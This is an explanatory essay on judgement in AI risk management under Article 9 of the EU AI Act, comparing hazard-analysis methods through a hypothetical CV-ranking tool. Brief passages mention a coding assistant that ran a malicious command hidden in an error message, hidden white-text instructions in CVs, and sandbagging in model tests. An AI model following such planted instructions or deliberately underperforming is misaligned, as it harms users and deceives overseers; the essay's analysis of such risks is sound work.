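# Judgement and discretion in identifying, assessing and mitigating AI risks

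## How risk management works and where it calls for judgement

Risk management means working out what harm a product or activity could do, deciding how much of that risk to accept, and reducing the rest. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants have worked this way for decades. Companies that build AI systems now do so too, some by choice and some because the law requires it. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 sets this requirement.

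In risk management, a harm is damage to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to another interest that the assessment is meant to protect. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it.

To illustrate the steps, this section uses a hypothetical software company that sells employers a tool for reading job applications and ranking the applicants. The tool ranks 10,000 people a year, 6,000 from group A and 4,000 from group B. The groups could be two sexes, two ethnic groups, or people without and with a disability. Recruiters see the ranking and mostly interview people from the top. The tool is a high-risk AI system under the AI Act, so the company may sell it only if the tool meets set requirements. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page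 of worked examples, includes an almost identical tool. The Commission classes that tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is still a primary input to their decision.

### The steps

The company first sets the scope by deciding what the tool is for, who will use it, whom it affects and which interests count. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call this stage planning and stress that choices made here shape which impacts get attention, whom the company consults and how much risk it will later find acceptable.

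The company next identifies risks by listing what could go wrong. The tool may have learned from past hiring decisions that favoured group A, and so rank qualified people from group B too low. It may misread CVs with an unusual layout. An employer may reject everyone below rank 50 without opening a single application. For each item, the company then estimates how probable and how severe the harm is, and evaluates the result against its risk acceptability criteria, which are its rules for deciding whether it may accept a residual risk.

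If the risk is too high, the company mitigates it. It might retrain the tool, add a check by a second recruiter, or warn employers about a known weakness. It then identifies and assesses the risks again, because a measure changes the system and can create new hazards. This cycle ends when the company accepts the residual risk, and starts again when the tool, its users or the evidence changes. If no measure brings the risk low enough, the company has to keep the tool off the market.

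ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers know as Guide 51, is the standard source for the safety version of this loop. It is advice from two worldwide federations of national standards bodies to the committees that write safety standards. It describes the same cycle for products of every kind, from design to disposal, and the cycle stops when the remaining risk is "tolerable". ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context based on society's current values, and treat "acceptable" as a synonym.

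ISO 31000, ISO's general standard for risk management (ISO, 2018), covers similar steps but defines risk differently. Ziosi and colleagues explain that ISO 31000 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including welcome effects, while Guide 51 deals with harm. An organisation that follows ISO 31000 may therefore insure itself against a risk, share it by contract, or take on more of it in pursuit of an opportunity. If the software company bought insurance against discrimination claims, it would have treated a risk in the sense of ISO 31000, but the risk in the sense of Guide 51 would be unchanged because the applicant who missed an interview would be no better off.

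ISO warns in its risk management standard that differences of opinion, biases, perceptions of risk and judgements may influence the analysis. It advises organisations to document these influences and report them to decision-makers. ISO's *Risk management* page lists a third edition of the standard as a committee draft.

### Article 9 of the AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act legally requires a loop of this kind for high-risk systems. The European Commission's online text, *Article 9*, gives the provision's ten paragraphs as they stood on 27 July 2026. A simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had amended the Act earlier that month, but *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to the wording of Article 9.

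Under paragraph 1, the provider's basic duty is to set up a risk management system, put it into practice, document it and maintain it. The provider is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Here that is the software company.

Paragraph 2 sets out a repeated risk management process, which has to run through the system's whole life with regular review. Under point (a), the provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under point (b), it estimates and evaluates risks, and under point (c), it evaluates others that come to light once customers use the system, for instance through complaints from people whose CVs the tool misread. Point (d) requires the provider to adopt risk management measures.

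The Act's wording leaves unclear whether a provider must identify and address risks from foreseeable misuse. Point (a), on identifying risks, mentions only use in line with the intended purpose. Point (b), on estimating them, adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, but point (d) requires measures only for the risks identified under point (a). Suppose the company's instructions tell recruiters to read every application, so that an employer who rejects everyone below rank 50 unread is misusing the tool. Read literally, these points would require the company to estimate that risk, but not to look for it first or respond to it. Paragraph 5 supports a broader reading, since it calls for the reduction of risks that the provider has identified and evaluated under paragraph 2 as a whole. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard written to support the Act, also places foreseeable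 misuse under risk identification. That is surely the better reading, because nobody can estimate a risk they have not identified, but the provider still has to interpret the law before assessing any risks.

Paragraph 3 narrows the task to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. The company probably can't stop an employer from refusing to interview anyone from group B, whatever the ranking, but it can probably reduce an employer's blind trust in the ranking by changing how the screen presents the list. Because the paragraph says "reasonably", the provider has to judge which risks fall on each side of that line.

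Paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider how the measures it takes under the Act's requirements on data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy affect one another. For example, records of who belongs to group B help the company to detect bias, but they are also sensitive data that it has to protect.

Under paragraph 5, risk reduction can stop only when the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase does not specify who makes that judgement or what level of risk is acceptable. The paragraph also requires measures to be taken in order, starting with design, as far as technically feasible, then controls for risks that design cannot eliminate, and then information and, where appropriate, training for deployers (the organisations that use the system).

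Paragraphs 6 to 8 require the provider to test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has already defined and that suit the system's intended purpose. Defining the thresholds first stops a company from choosing them to fit its test results. The text specifies no metrics or threshold values, so the software company decides whether to measure, for example, the share of each group that reaches the top 50 or the share of qualified people whom the tool ranks too low.

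Paragraph 9 requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. This matters if employers use the tool to recruit apprentices. Paragraph 10 lets companies that already have procedures for managing risk under other EU laws combine them with the procedures required here.

The Act does not cite Guide 51, but the two texts match step for step.

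| Step | ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Likely users and others affected; intended use; reasonably foreseeable misuse | Intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse (2a, 2b); minors and vulnerable groups (9) |
| Identification | Each hazard, at every stage of use | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks (2a) |
| Estimation and evaluation | Risk to the affected group of users | Risks in intended use and misuse (2b); risks found after release (2c) |
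| Mitigation | Safe design, then guards, then information for users | Design, then controls, then information and training (5) |
| Checking | Validation of the measures, for example by tests | Tests against thresholds set in advance (6 to 8) |
| End of the loop | Tolerable risk | Acceptable residual risk, for each hazard and overall (5) |

ISO/IEC and Article 9 match less closely on what counts as harm. ISO/IEC defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Article 9 covers fundamental rights instead of property and the environment, so a procedure developed around physical injuries now has to handle discrimination as well. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard has a separate annex on fundamental rights.

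ISO/IEC and Article 9 also differ on who does the assessing. ISO/IEC ask each standards committee to decide whether to assess a product's known hazards itself or leave the task to manufacturers. Article 9 gives the task to the provider. The European draft standard would leave it with providers, who would have to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk. The draft specifies no acceptable levels.

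### Four meanings of "subjective"

People who distrust this procedure tend to call it subjective. The word conflates at least four problems, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

Factual uncertainty exists where a question has a true answer that the assessor does not know. Suppose the company has experts review a random sample of 200 applicants from group B, and they find that the tool ranked 10 of them wrongly low. The best estimate is 5%, or 200 of the 4,000 people a year. But at the usual 95% confidence level, this result is compatible with a true rate from about 2.4% to 9%, or roughly 100 to 360 people. A larger sample would narrow the range.

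A value judgement concerns what matters, or how much. Suppose testing has removed nearly all doubt about the error rates, and the company must choose between two settings. With the equal setting, the tool wrongly ranks 300 people low each year, 180 from group A and 120 from group B, or 3% of each group. With the low-error setting, it wrongly ranks only 260 people low, but 100 of them come from group A (1.7%) and 160 from group B (4%). That is 40 fewer people overall but 40 more in group B. Further testing can't settle the choice, because two careful people can agree on all these figures and still choose differently if one cares more about equal treatment and the other about the total.

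Discretion is the authority to choose among several permitted answers. Article 9 requires regular review but sets no interval, so the software company may review every three months and a competitor every six, even if they hold the same values and neither has made a mistake. A single decision often involves both discretion and value judgement, as when a manager has the authority to pick one of the two settings. Discretion and value judgement are still separable, because if the legislator fixed a maximum gap between the groups' error rates, the manager would lose the discretion and the legislator would make the value judgement.

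Plain error means getting something wrong. For example, an analyst reporting on the low-error setting might divide the 160 people from group B by all 10,000 applicants instead of the correct 4,000. This gives a rate of 1.6%, just below group A's 1.7%, so the report doesn't show group B's disadvantage. A colleague who checks the arithmetic will find the mistake.

When two companies reach opposite conclusions about similar tools, the disagreement alone does not reveal which of these produced it.

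### The argument that the result may be rhetoric

Skalt, Brinker and Pleil argue in *Objective Assessment of Reasonable Machines* (2023) that the result of a risk assessment may depend more on persuasion than on fact. They wrote while the AI Act was still a draft, but Article 9 of the final Act keeps the sequence they criticise (identify, evaluate, treat).

They start from the premise that risk management generally calls for an objective inventory of the harms a system might do. But they argue that the assessor's own view cannot be eliminated from identifying risks, assessing them or choosing measures to address them. They read the Act's list of factors to consider as an attempt to limit the influence of that view.

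The next premise is that nobody can definitively quantify intangible damage, such as an applicant's humiliation at an unfair rejection. An assessor can only argue about such harm in words. The company may turn the words into a score, perhaps four out of five for severity, but on this account the score rests on subjective associations and adds no precision. From these premises they conclude that the result may be a matter of rhetoric, though they do not say that this holds for every assessment.

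Skalt and colleagues also see a tendency for the provider's rhetoric to play down risks to third parties. The provider wants to sell its system, but it need not be acting in bad faith. Arguing for one's own interests is natural, and a firm of engineers may lack the competence for a human rights assessment.

Despite these weaknesses, they still consider risk management an appropriate tool in general, provided it is used to inform decisions and not to calculate them. Supervision by authorities makes assessments more objective, but it is costly and may be slow to take effect, and common standards take even longer. They advise lawmakers to consider carefully which uses to leave to risk management and which to ban outright. For instance, they doubt that a provider's assessment would do justice to asylum seekers who face a polygraph, a use that the draft Act classed as high-risk but did not prohibit.

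The opening premise is mostly a matter of interpreting texts, since one can dispute whether ISO/IEC's "each hazard" or Article 9's known and reasonably foreseeable risks amount to an objective inventory. The rest of the argument needs evidence. For the premise about the assessor's view, the size of the effect matters more than its existence. If ten competent teams assessed the ranking tool separately, their lists, estimates and measures might differ slightly or greatly. Testing the premise about scores would require studies of whether people who rate intangible harms agree, and whether shared definitions bring their ratings closer. Testing the claim about self-interest would require comparing companies' own assessments with those of outsiders.

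Skalt and colleagues offer no measurements on any of these points. They say each step leaves room for error, interpretation, judgement and preference, but then treat all four as subjectivity. Their conclusion about rhetoric depends on how much each contributes to the variation between assessors. If most of that variation came from arithmetic mistakes and small samples, checking and more data would remove much of it, leaving little for persuasion to influence.

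## Deciding what to look for and how to look

If ten competent teams assessed the ranking tool separately, their assessments would start to differ before any team wrote down a risk. Each team has to decide what is part of the system, what the tool is for, whose interests count, and what a right such as equal treatment protects. It then chooses how to search for hazards, which affects the hazards it finds.

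Someone also has to decide whether a search for risks is worth the time. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study of one method for finding risks in hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics over six months and completed eight analyses. Seven others did not go ahead because the participants had no time, and three because the person responsible thought an analysis unnecessary. The person in charge of the unit or process always made the decision, so they were deciding whether to have their own work examined.

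### Boundary, purpose and people

The software company could define its system as the ranking model alone, or it could include the screen, the recruiters, the employer's rules and every other employer who buys the tool. The narrow definition is enough to study the model's error rate, but the company needs the wide one to take account of an applicant whose CV the tool misreads at thirty employers in a row. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) points out that such systems apply the same decision rules to everyone, so even a small bias can affect large parts of the population.

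A boundary can also be too loose to be useful. One of the AI systems that Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) analysed in *From Silos to Systems* generates images from text. A boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague for them to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard. They instead drew the boundary around making and publishing one specific output, where the user's prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish all offered some control.

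Providers largely determine a system's intended purpose by what they write about it. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard uses the AI Act's definition of intended purpose, which is the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the provider of a hiring tool instructs employers to read every application, an employer who rejects applications unread is ignoring that instruction. But if the provider also promises in its brochure that the tool will cut 500 applications to 10 in a minute, the same employer is arguably using the tool as advertised.

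Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use of a system outside its intended purpose that can result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. CEN-CENELEC add that it covers all types of relevant users and can be unintentional. The definition sets no minimum probability. It surely covers a recruiter trusting the tool's list too much. It is harder to say whether it covers an employer running existing staff through the tool to decide whom to dismiss, and the answer chosen by the company assessing the tool determines whether its analysis includes dismissals. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

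They also describe a standard from the engineers' association IEEE that requires developers to identify everyone a system affects, directly or indirectly. Its example for self-driving cars includes drivers, pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. A similar list for the ranking tool might include people who never apply because they expect software to reject them.

Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce, so it may then exclude those people after all, because the company can do little about applicants who stay away. Orwat and colleagues criticise the Act for not considering such chilling effects. The limit is defensible, since a provider can hardly answer for what it cannot change, but nobody may be responsible for assessing the excluded harms, because the Act requires only certain deployers to do their own assessment of the impact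 on fundamental rights. The company also can't tell whether it could reduce a risk until it has described it, so it would do better to list the risks first and then exclude some, with reasons.

### What a right protects

Orwat and colleagues use the term "normative ambiguity" for disagreement among the people who regulate a risk over which values, concepts and priorities they should use to appraise it. Everyone would agree that a broken leg is a harm, but whether an applicant has suffered a harm to dignity, autonomy or equal treatment depends on what those words mean.

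According to one established formula, treating a person as a mere object for other people's ends violates their dignity. A strict reader could object to any tool that scores an applicant from patterns in other people's data, even if the score is accurate. The company would then need to list "rejected without anyone considering the person as an individual" as a risk, and better accuracy would not reduce it. A more permissive reader would accept the score as long as a recruiter looks at the application and can explain the outcome. Orwat and colleagues find that nobody has yet developed the concept of dignity far enough to supply criteria for a risk assessment.

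The risks to autonomy that a company looks for also depend on how it interprets autonomy. German law recognises a right to informational self-determination, which many read as control over one's own data. A company that adopts this reading will look for missing consent and for errors that applicants cannot correct. Others think the right protects the free development of personality. They would also look for applicants who give up a trade union post because they fear that some unknown criterion might count it against them.

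Whether the same figures reveal a risk can depend on how equal treatment is defined. Suppose employers interview 660 of the 6,000 applicants from group A (11%) and 340 of the 4,000 from group B (8.5%). All the interviewees are qualified, and the full pool contains 1,980 qualified people from group A and 1,020 from group B. Group B is at a disadvantage if equal treatment means equal interview rates, but not if it means equal chances for qualified applicants, because a third of them in each group got an interview. Someone else might ask why a smaller share of group B is counted as qualified in the first place. Orwat and colleagues also cite a Finnish tribunal that, in a credit case, objected to judging one person by statistics about others, and on that view neither comparison is enough to decide whether treatment was equal.

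The room for interpretation is limited because, as Orwat and colleagues acknowledge, a long history of case law has made fundamental rights considerably more concrete. But judges rule on specific cases after the event, and their reasoning is hard to turn into general rules that a developer can apply beforehand. Orwat and colleagues want the basic choices to be made through democratic processes. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how much providers' interpretations differ.

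### Methods of searching

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team works through a design one part at a time. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes it as a structured brainstorming technique from the 1960s. The team starts from a description of the design and notes what each part should do. It then combines a property of the part, such as amount or timing, with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less", and looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation. The product is a table. The members choose how finely to divide the design, which properties to examine and which causes are credible enough to record. For the ranking tool, they might write:

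| Part | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the CV | No text | The applicant uploads a scanned image | The tool scores a blank page and puts the person last |
| Reading the CV | Less work history | A two-column layout hides half the jobs | A qualified person ranks too low |
| Scoring | More weight on unbroken employment | Past employers preferred it | People who took parental or sick leave drop down the list |
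| Showing the list | Late score | A queue delays applications sent on the last day | The recruiter fills the interviews before the names appear |

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components of a system or the steps of a process. The analyst works from a diagram or process map, lists the ways each component or step can fail, and traces the causes and effects. The failures go into a table, and analysts usually rank them by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. For the ranking tool, many entries would match those from HAZOP, because some faults, such as a CV reader dropping half the text, are plainly failures. Other entries depend on what the analyst counts as a component or step, and as a failure. For example, the table may leave out a recruiter who follows the ranking exactly as the process map prescribes.

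Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) addresses accidents that happen even though every component works correctly. Rismani and colleagues describe four steps. First, the analyst identifies the losses to prevent, meaning damage to anything a stakeholder values, along with the system's boundary and the hazards that could lead to those losses. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. Third, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands or omissions that lead to a hazard. Fourth, the analyst works out how each unsafe control action could come about and what requirement would prevent it.

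Let the loss be that a qualified person misses an interview because of their group. The software company controls the tool by training and updating it, the employer controls recruiters through rules and targets, and recruiters control who gets an interview. STPA distinguishes four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

| Type | Example in the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action | The recruiter does not open applications below rank 50 |
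| Someone takes it when they should not | The company retrains the tool on choices that merely followed its own ranking |
| Wrong time or order | The employer sends rejections before a second recruiter has checked the list |
| Wrong duration | The employer keeps using a ranking set up for one job after the duties have changed |

A search that examines each part separately easily misses hazards like the one in the retraining entry, because the CV reader, the recruiter and the retraining can all work as planned. Suppose the tool wrongly ranks 120 people from group B low each year. Recruiters interview from the top, so almost none of the 120 gets an interview. The company then retrains the tool on the people employers hired. Those records contain almost nothing about the 120, so they can't reveal the mistake, and retraining may reinforce it.

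Conversely, the STPA table has no entry for scanned CVs. Each method makes some hazards easier to find, but a thorough team could find either hazard with either method. HAZOP members may choose feedback as a property to examine, and an STPA analyst looking for causes may consider the CV reader.

According to Rismani and colleagues, an STPA analyst has to interpret at every step, deciding what counts as a loss, where the system's boundary lies, which components act as controllers and what makes an action unsafe. One of their cases is a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Its warnings are nominally advice, but if the hospital requires doctors to use it, the system constrains them and becomes a controller. An employer gives a ranking tool much the same power by expecting recruiters to clear 200 applications an hour, or one every 18 seconds. Rismani carried out all three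 analyses and had experts and co-authors check them. The study therefore shows that an analyst can apply STPA to AI systems, but not whether a second analyst would have drawn the same diagrams.

An analyst can use a description of the system to search incident databases for similar past cases, which gives a list of harms and sometimes their causes. The analyst has to decide which cases count as similar. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many AI databases rely on voluntary reports, which may favour incidents that attract publicity over those that are most probable or severe. Errors in hiring software are especially likely to go unreported, because applicants rarely find out that a tool has wrongly ranked them too low.

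Red teaming means attacking a system to see how it fails. It requires a working version, a goal and a budget, and it produces failures that the developer can study. Testers of a CV-screening tool might submit the same CV under names typical of different groups, or hide praise in white text that only the tool can read. The organiser chooses who attacks, what counts as a success and when to stop. Unsuccessful attacks are weak evidence of safety. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that bound holds only for the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

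### How much the results differ

Experiments outside AI give some idea of how much the list depends on the method and the people. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Each of three groups of seven students used all three methods, applying each one to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance.

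On average, STPA accounted for 44% of the safety requirements the groups wrote down, FMEA for 33% and fault trees for 23%. STPA also took the longest, at 116 minutes compared with 94 and 88 for the other two. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call these percentages recall, but they divided each method's output by the total for all three methods, so the figures add up to 100%. The percentages therefore compare how much each method produced, but don't measure what share of the real hazards it found. The comparison is also based on nine group reports by people with little experience of safety analysis.

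In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared the risks that two methods identified in a London service for patients who take the blood thinner warfarin. Two groups of five, matched by profession, worked from the same map of the service with the same facilitators. One group spent two hours on SWIFT, a quicker method related to HAZOP that uses "what if" questions, and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72. With partial matches counted as half, the FMEA group found 37% of the SWIFT group's risks, and the SWIFT group found 32% of the FMEA group's. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated most serious and marked for further analysis had a full match on the SWIFT list.

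Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate how many risks existed in total, as biologists do when they catch, mark and recatch fish. With about 23 risks in common, the estimated total is roughly 61 × 72 ÷ 23, or 190. The two groups together had found about 110, so both would have missed about 80. This calculation assumes that the searches were independent and that every risk was equally easy to find. Obvious risks tend to appear on both lists, which would make 190 too low, while overly strict matching would make it too high. Matching the risks also required judgement, and the two researchers who compared the lists at first agreed only moderately, scoring 0.48 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

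The choice of scope weakened the analysis as much as the methods did. The map covered only steps under the service's own control, so both workshops largely missed the risks that arise when patients move from one service to another, which earlier investigations had found to be the most serious. A provider that applies Article 9(3) too early could make the same mistake. Potts and colleagues recommend recording issues that seem out of scope and reviewing them regularly.

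The study's two groups differed in method, members and time, so it cannot separate the effects of these differences. In a comparison at two English hospitals, two teams used the same method, FMEA, on the same process, treatment with the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the teams' work with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the nine they had missed were omitted doses, which the HAZOP guideword "no" would probably have brought up at once. The reports are also incomplete, since they contain only what staff noticed and chose to report.

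Skalt, Brinker and Pleil offered no such measurements for their claim that the assessor's own view enters the identification of risks. The effect was large in the antibiotic study, where two-thirds of each team's list was missing from the other's. But much of the difference consisted of omissions, many of which a company can fix by pooling lists from several teams and methods, as Potts and colleagues advise. Such pooling remains uncommon in at least one field with long experience of hazard analysis. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, of which 48 used FMEA and only 12 combined two methods.

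### The same choices in frontier AI

A developer of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, has a harder time deciding which risks to look for than the maker of a ranking tool, because its model has no single purpose. Many companies narrow the task in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. Ziosi and colleagues find that these frameworks concentrate on capabilities, such as helping to build chemical or biological weapons or automating AI research. Some also cover tendencies such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in tests. The frameworks are less systematic about how customers deploy a model and what access it has, though a model that can only answer questions poses different hazards from one that can send emails and run code.

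STPA would bring back some of that setting. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) inverts hazards into constraints on the whole system. One requires safeguards and oversight to always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. Another requires the system to detect any mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. A test of the model alone would not show whether anyone is watching for that mismatch.

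*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) makes the stronger argument that, without a systematic search, developers cannot be highly certain that they have missed no significant risk. It cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google judged that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had been done earlier. This is a hindsight judgement about the reliability of online services. The hospital studies also suggest that a systematic search is not enough for high certainty, since large gaps remained despite trained facilitators and a fixed procedure.

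The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, leaves developers less choice about which risks to examine. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and requires every developer that signs it to examine four "systemic" risks, meaning risks whose effects could spread widely through the economy or society. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

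Signatories must also search for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In this open-ended search, they have to consider what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what tools and access it has, and the context of its use. Every signatory must therefore include biological weapons on its list, but each has to judge whether, for example, discrimination by hiring products built on its model is widespread enough to count as systemic.

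The ranking tool could be such a product. An update from the model's developer could change how the model treats career breaks, and so change the ranking overnight. The developer might regard hiring as its customer's business, and the software company might treat the model as a finished part from a supplier. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies have no standard way to list such dependencies, or to divide responsibility for them, when they set the scope of their assessments.

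## Can a list of AI harms be complete and objective?

A company can make its list longer by pooling lists from several teams, but it still won't know when the list is finished. If ten teams assess the ranking tool and together record 300 risks, an eleventh may still add one. Skalt, Brinker and Pleil start their criticism of risk assessment from the premise that it calls for an objective inventory of harms, and the hospital studies might suggest that nobody can produce one. Whether anyone can depends on what "complete" and "objective" mean, since some kinds of completeness are easy to achieve and others can't be achieved.

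### Three senses of "complete"

A list can be complete relative to a fixed scheme. Suppose the software company asks three questions about every applicant: whether the person belongs to group A or group B, whether they are qualified, and whether the tool ranked them in the top 50. Each question has two answers, so there are eight possible outcomes, and the company can prove, without reading any applications, that it has listed them all. A HAZOP team that has applied every guideword to every part of a design has covered its scheme in the same way. But the company chose the questions, and the eight outcomes don't cover a leaked CV or someone who never applied.

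Adding a category for "everything else" makes any list of harms complete. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) presents a database that by March 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. One of its two schemes classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether they occur before or after deployment. Each of these classifications includes an "other" option, so any risk fits somewhere. "Other" accounts for 21% of the classified risks on cause, about 30% on intent and 25% on timing. The label is accurate where a framework is vague or where people and machines both contribute to a risk, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to test.

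A list is complete for an open world if it contains every harm a system could cause to anyone, in any use, alongside any other system and over any length of time. People who ask for a full inventory of AI harms usually seem to mean something like this.

Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, come close to attempting a complete and objective list. They sort 66 types of harm into eleven categories and name "normative completeness" as one of their aims. To test the categories, they removed each in turn and asked whether some harms could then no longer be expressed without losing their moral meaning. This was true for every category, which shows that all eleven are needed but not that they cover every harm. They also checked the taxonomy against more than 1,500 recorded AI incidents and 16 works of science fiction. That is a better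 test of coverage, though it can only use harms that somebody has already recorded or imagined. Their separate list of possible victims relies on catch-all entries such as "other groups" and "other lifeforms".

### The argument from an open world

The case against open-world completeness has four premises: people find new uses for a system, systems interact in ways nobody listed, some effects spread slowly through society, and ideas of harm change. The premises are not equally strong, but any one would be enough if what it describes produced a harm that no list could have included.

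Social media posts provide evidence of harms from new uses of AI. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026, into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. About 8,500 posts fell into a subcategory for grief at losing an AI companion. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and temporarily withdrew the older GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The researchers found no direct equivalent of this subcategory in any expert taxonomy they reviewed.

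The AI Risk Repository already has a category for people who come to depend on AI systems emotionally, and the grief looks like an instance of it. But a company working from that category would probably look for harm while people are using the product, and this harm came from taking the product away. The remedies differ too, since advance notice and a way to save old conversations might help grieving users. New uses are therefore more likely to leave gaps in a detailed list than in a coarse one. They are also a smaller problem for a product with one purpose. The company that sells the ranking tool can restrict it to job applications by contract, while the developer of a general-purpose model cannot narrow its uses nearly as far.

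A list of AI harms cannot include every harmful interaction between a system's parts, because there are too many combinations to check. A hiring system with ten parts has 45 pairs of parts, 120 sets of three, and 1,013 combinations of two or more, before counting differences in order and timing. Most of these combinations are harmless, and a team can describe a type of harmful interaction without listing every instance. For example, one Reddit user reported that a coding assistant met an installation error and, while trying to fix it, ran a malicious command hidden in the error message. Nobody could have listed that message in advance, but the entry "The assistant follows instructions hidden in text that it reads" would have covered it, and would also cover hidden instructions in a CV. A list of types might therefore be complete even though a list of instances cannot be, but most existing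 lists omit at least one type: only 7% of the frameworks in the AI Risk Repository include risks from several AI systems interacting.

Slow social effects are hard to observe. If rejected applicants from group B stop training for a profession, the shortage may take ten years to appear, and by then it will have many other possible causes. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, found that socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of the risks that researchers describe but only 4% of the incidents in a database of news reports. They explain that such harms take longer to materialise and are harder to trace, so the news covers them less. But researchers have described these harms, which shows that people can name slow harms in advance, even though delay makes them hard to confirm and measure. The difficulty of observing slow effects therefore does little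 to prove that a list of harms must be incomplete, but it is a good reason not to treat a record of past incidents as a full list.

A list of harms can also become incomplete because ideas of harm change, which better foresight about technology would not prevent. Only two of the frameworks in the repository mention AI welfare, meaning the possibility that AI systems have interests of their own. If people later agree that they do, nearly every list written today will have omitted harms to AI systems. A company can reasonably cover only what counts as harm now if its product will be replaced in three years, but it is then relying on current values and no longer claiming that its list is complete for an open world.

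The argument succeeds, mainly because of new uses and changing values. Even if an open-world list were complete, nobody could recognise it as such without knowing that no unlisted harm exists. However, the argument has limited consequences for Article 9 of the AI Act, because the article requires providers to identify only known and reasonably foreseeable risks. A provider can meet that duty even if its list omits harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

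### Completeness and objectivity are separate

In this section, a list is objective if it does not depend on who compiles it. Such a list can still be incomplete, because ten teams could all write down the same five hazards and all forget about scanned CVs.

A list of harms can include everyone affected without showing which groups fare worse. With the low-error setting, the ranking tool wrongly ranks 260 people low each year. The company could record this in one row, as 260 of 10,000 applicants (2.6%), or in two rows, as 100 of 6,000 from group A (1.7%) and 160 of 4,000 from group B (4%). Only the second version shows that group B fares worse. Someone else might want separate rows for women with disabilities, who could fare worse than either women or people with disabilities as a whole. Each of these divisions covers all 260 people, but the error figures don't determine which one to use,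 because that depends on which differences between people matter.

Published taxonomies can also use one label for different harms. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" may refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. The Reddit taxonomy divides privacy into exposure of personal information, leaks of business secrets, training on people's data without consent, and surveillance. Each calls for a different response, and a company that lists privacy as a single risk might address one and assume it has dealt with them all.

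A missing category can distort the others. Rao and colleagues classified the same set of developers' risks under two schemes. The older one, from Google DeepMind, has no category for ordinary system failures, and over 62% of the risks fell under "representation and toxicity". The AI Risk Repository's scheme has a category for such failures, and 44% of the risks fell under "discrimination and toxicity", the nearest equivalent to DeepMind's category. The first result alone would make developers seem more concerned with bias and offensive content than they were.

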